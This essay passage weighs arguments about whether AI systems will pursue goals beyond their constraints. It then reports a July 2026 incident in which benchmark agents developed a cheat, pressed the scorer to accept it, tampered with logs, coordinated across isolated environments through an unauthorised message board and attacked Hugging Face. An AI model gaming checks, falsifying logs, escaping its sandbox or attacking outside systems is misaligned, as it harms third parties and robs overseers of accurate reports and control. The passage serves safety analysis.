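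According to this reply, safe utility functions exist, but companies won't end up with them. The reply depends on three empirical claims: systems that pursue results in the wider world are easier to train than constrained ones, they do better in competition, and they will become more common once AI systems do most AI research.

The first claim has some support, because developers can often check a result more easily than they can judge every action that led to it. Choosing actions by their expected consequences may also let a system surpass the people whose work it learned from, which is harder through imitation alone. The second claim depends on how people respond to harmful systems. A ruthless trading program may earn more than a law-abiding one, but not if regulators catch it and shut it down. The third claim is the hardest to assess. An AI system that improves itself might remove a constraint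 because it obstructs its goal, or keep the constraint because it is part of what the system cares about, just as people usually want to go on being kind to those they love.

None of the three claims requires a single simple goal. A system with a thousand strange goals could compete with humans for energy and land just as a paperclip maximiser would. But a system that cares even a little about people might leave them some of these resources, so the content of its goals would still matter a great deal.

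### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence about what agents do when a task gives them a reason to break rules. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

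About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR reported that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that, according to OpenAI, the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

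On either account, the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and most of what Greenblatt describes happened within a week. They still attacked an outside company, because they could do much more than their task required. A chess program is harmless partly because it can only make chess moves, and a narrow goal does not give the same protection against an agent that can write code and reach other computers.

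Nobody has shown that these agents had a utility function that covered anything beyond the evaluation. They may have learned in training to get a high score by any available means, or copied a plan that another agent posted on the message board. They also did not all behave alike, and the investigators' report quotes one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. The agents were instructed to hack in the evaluation, so the results may be weak evidence of how they would behave when running a shop or answering letters.

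Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on the investigation, according to the report's opening. METR has since asked AI companies to record such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and deployment produced them. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* similarly suggests that finding out which goals an advanced system is likely to develop can matter more than finding a formal model of how it decides.
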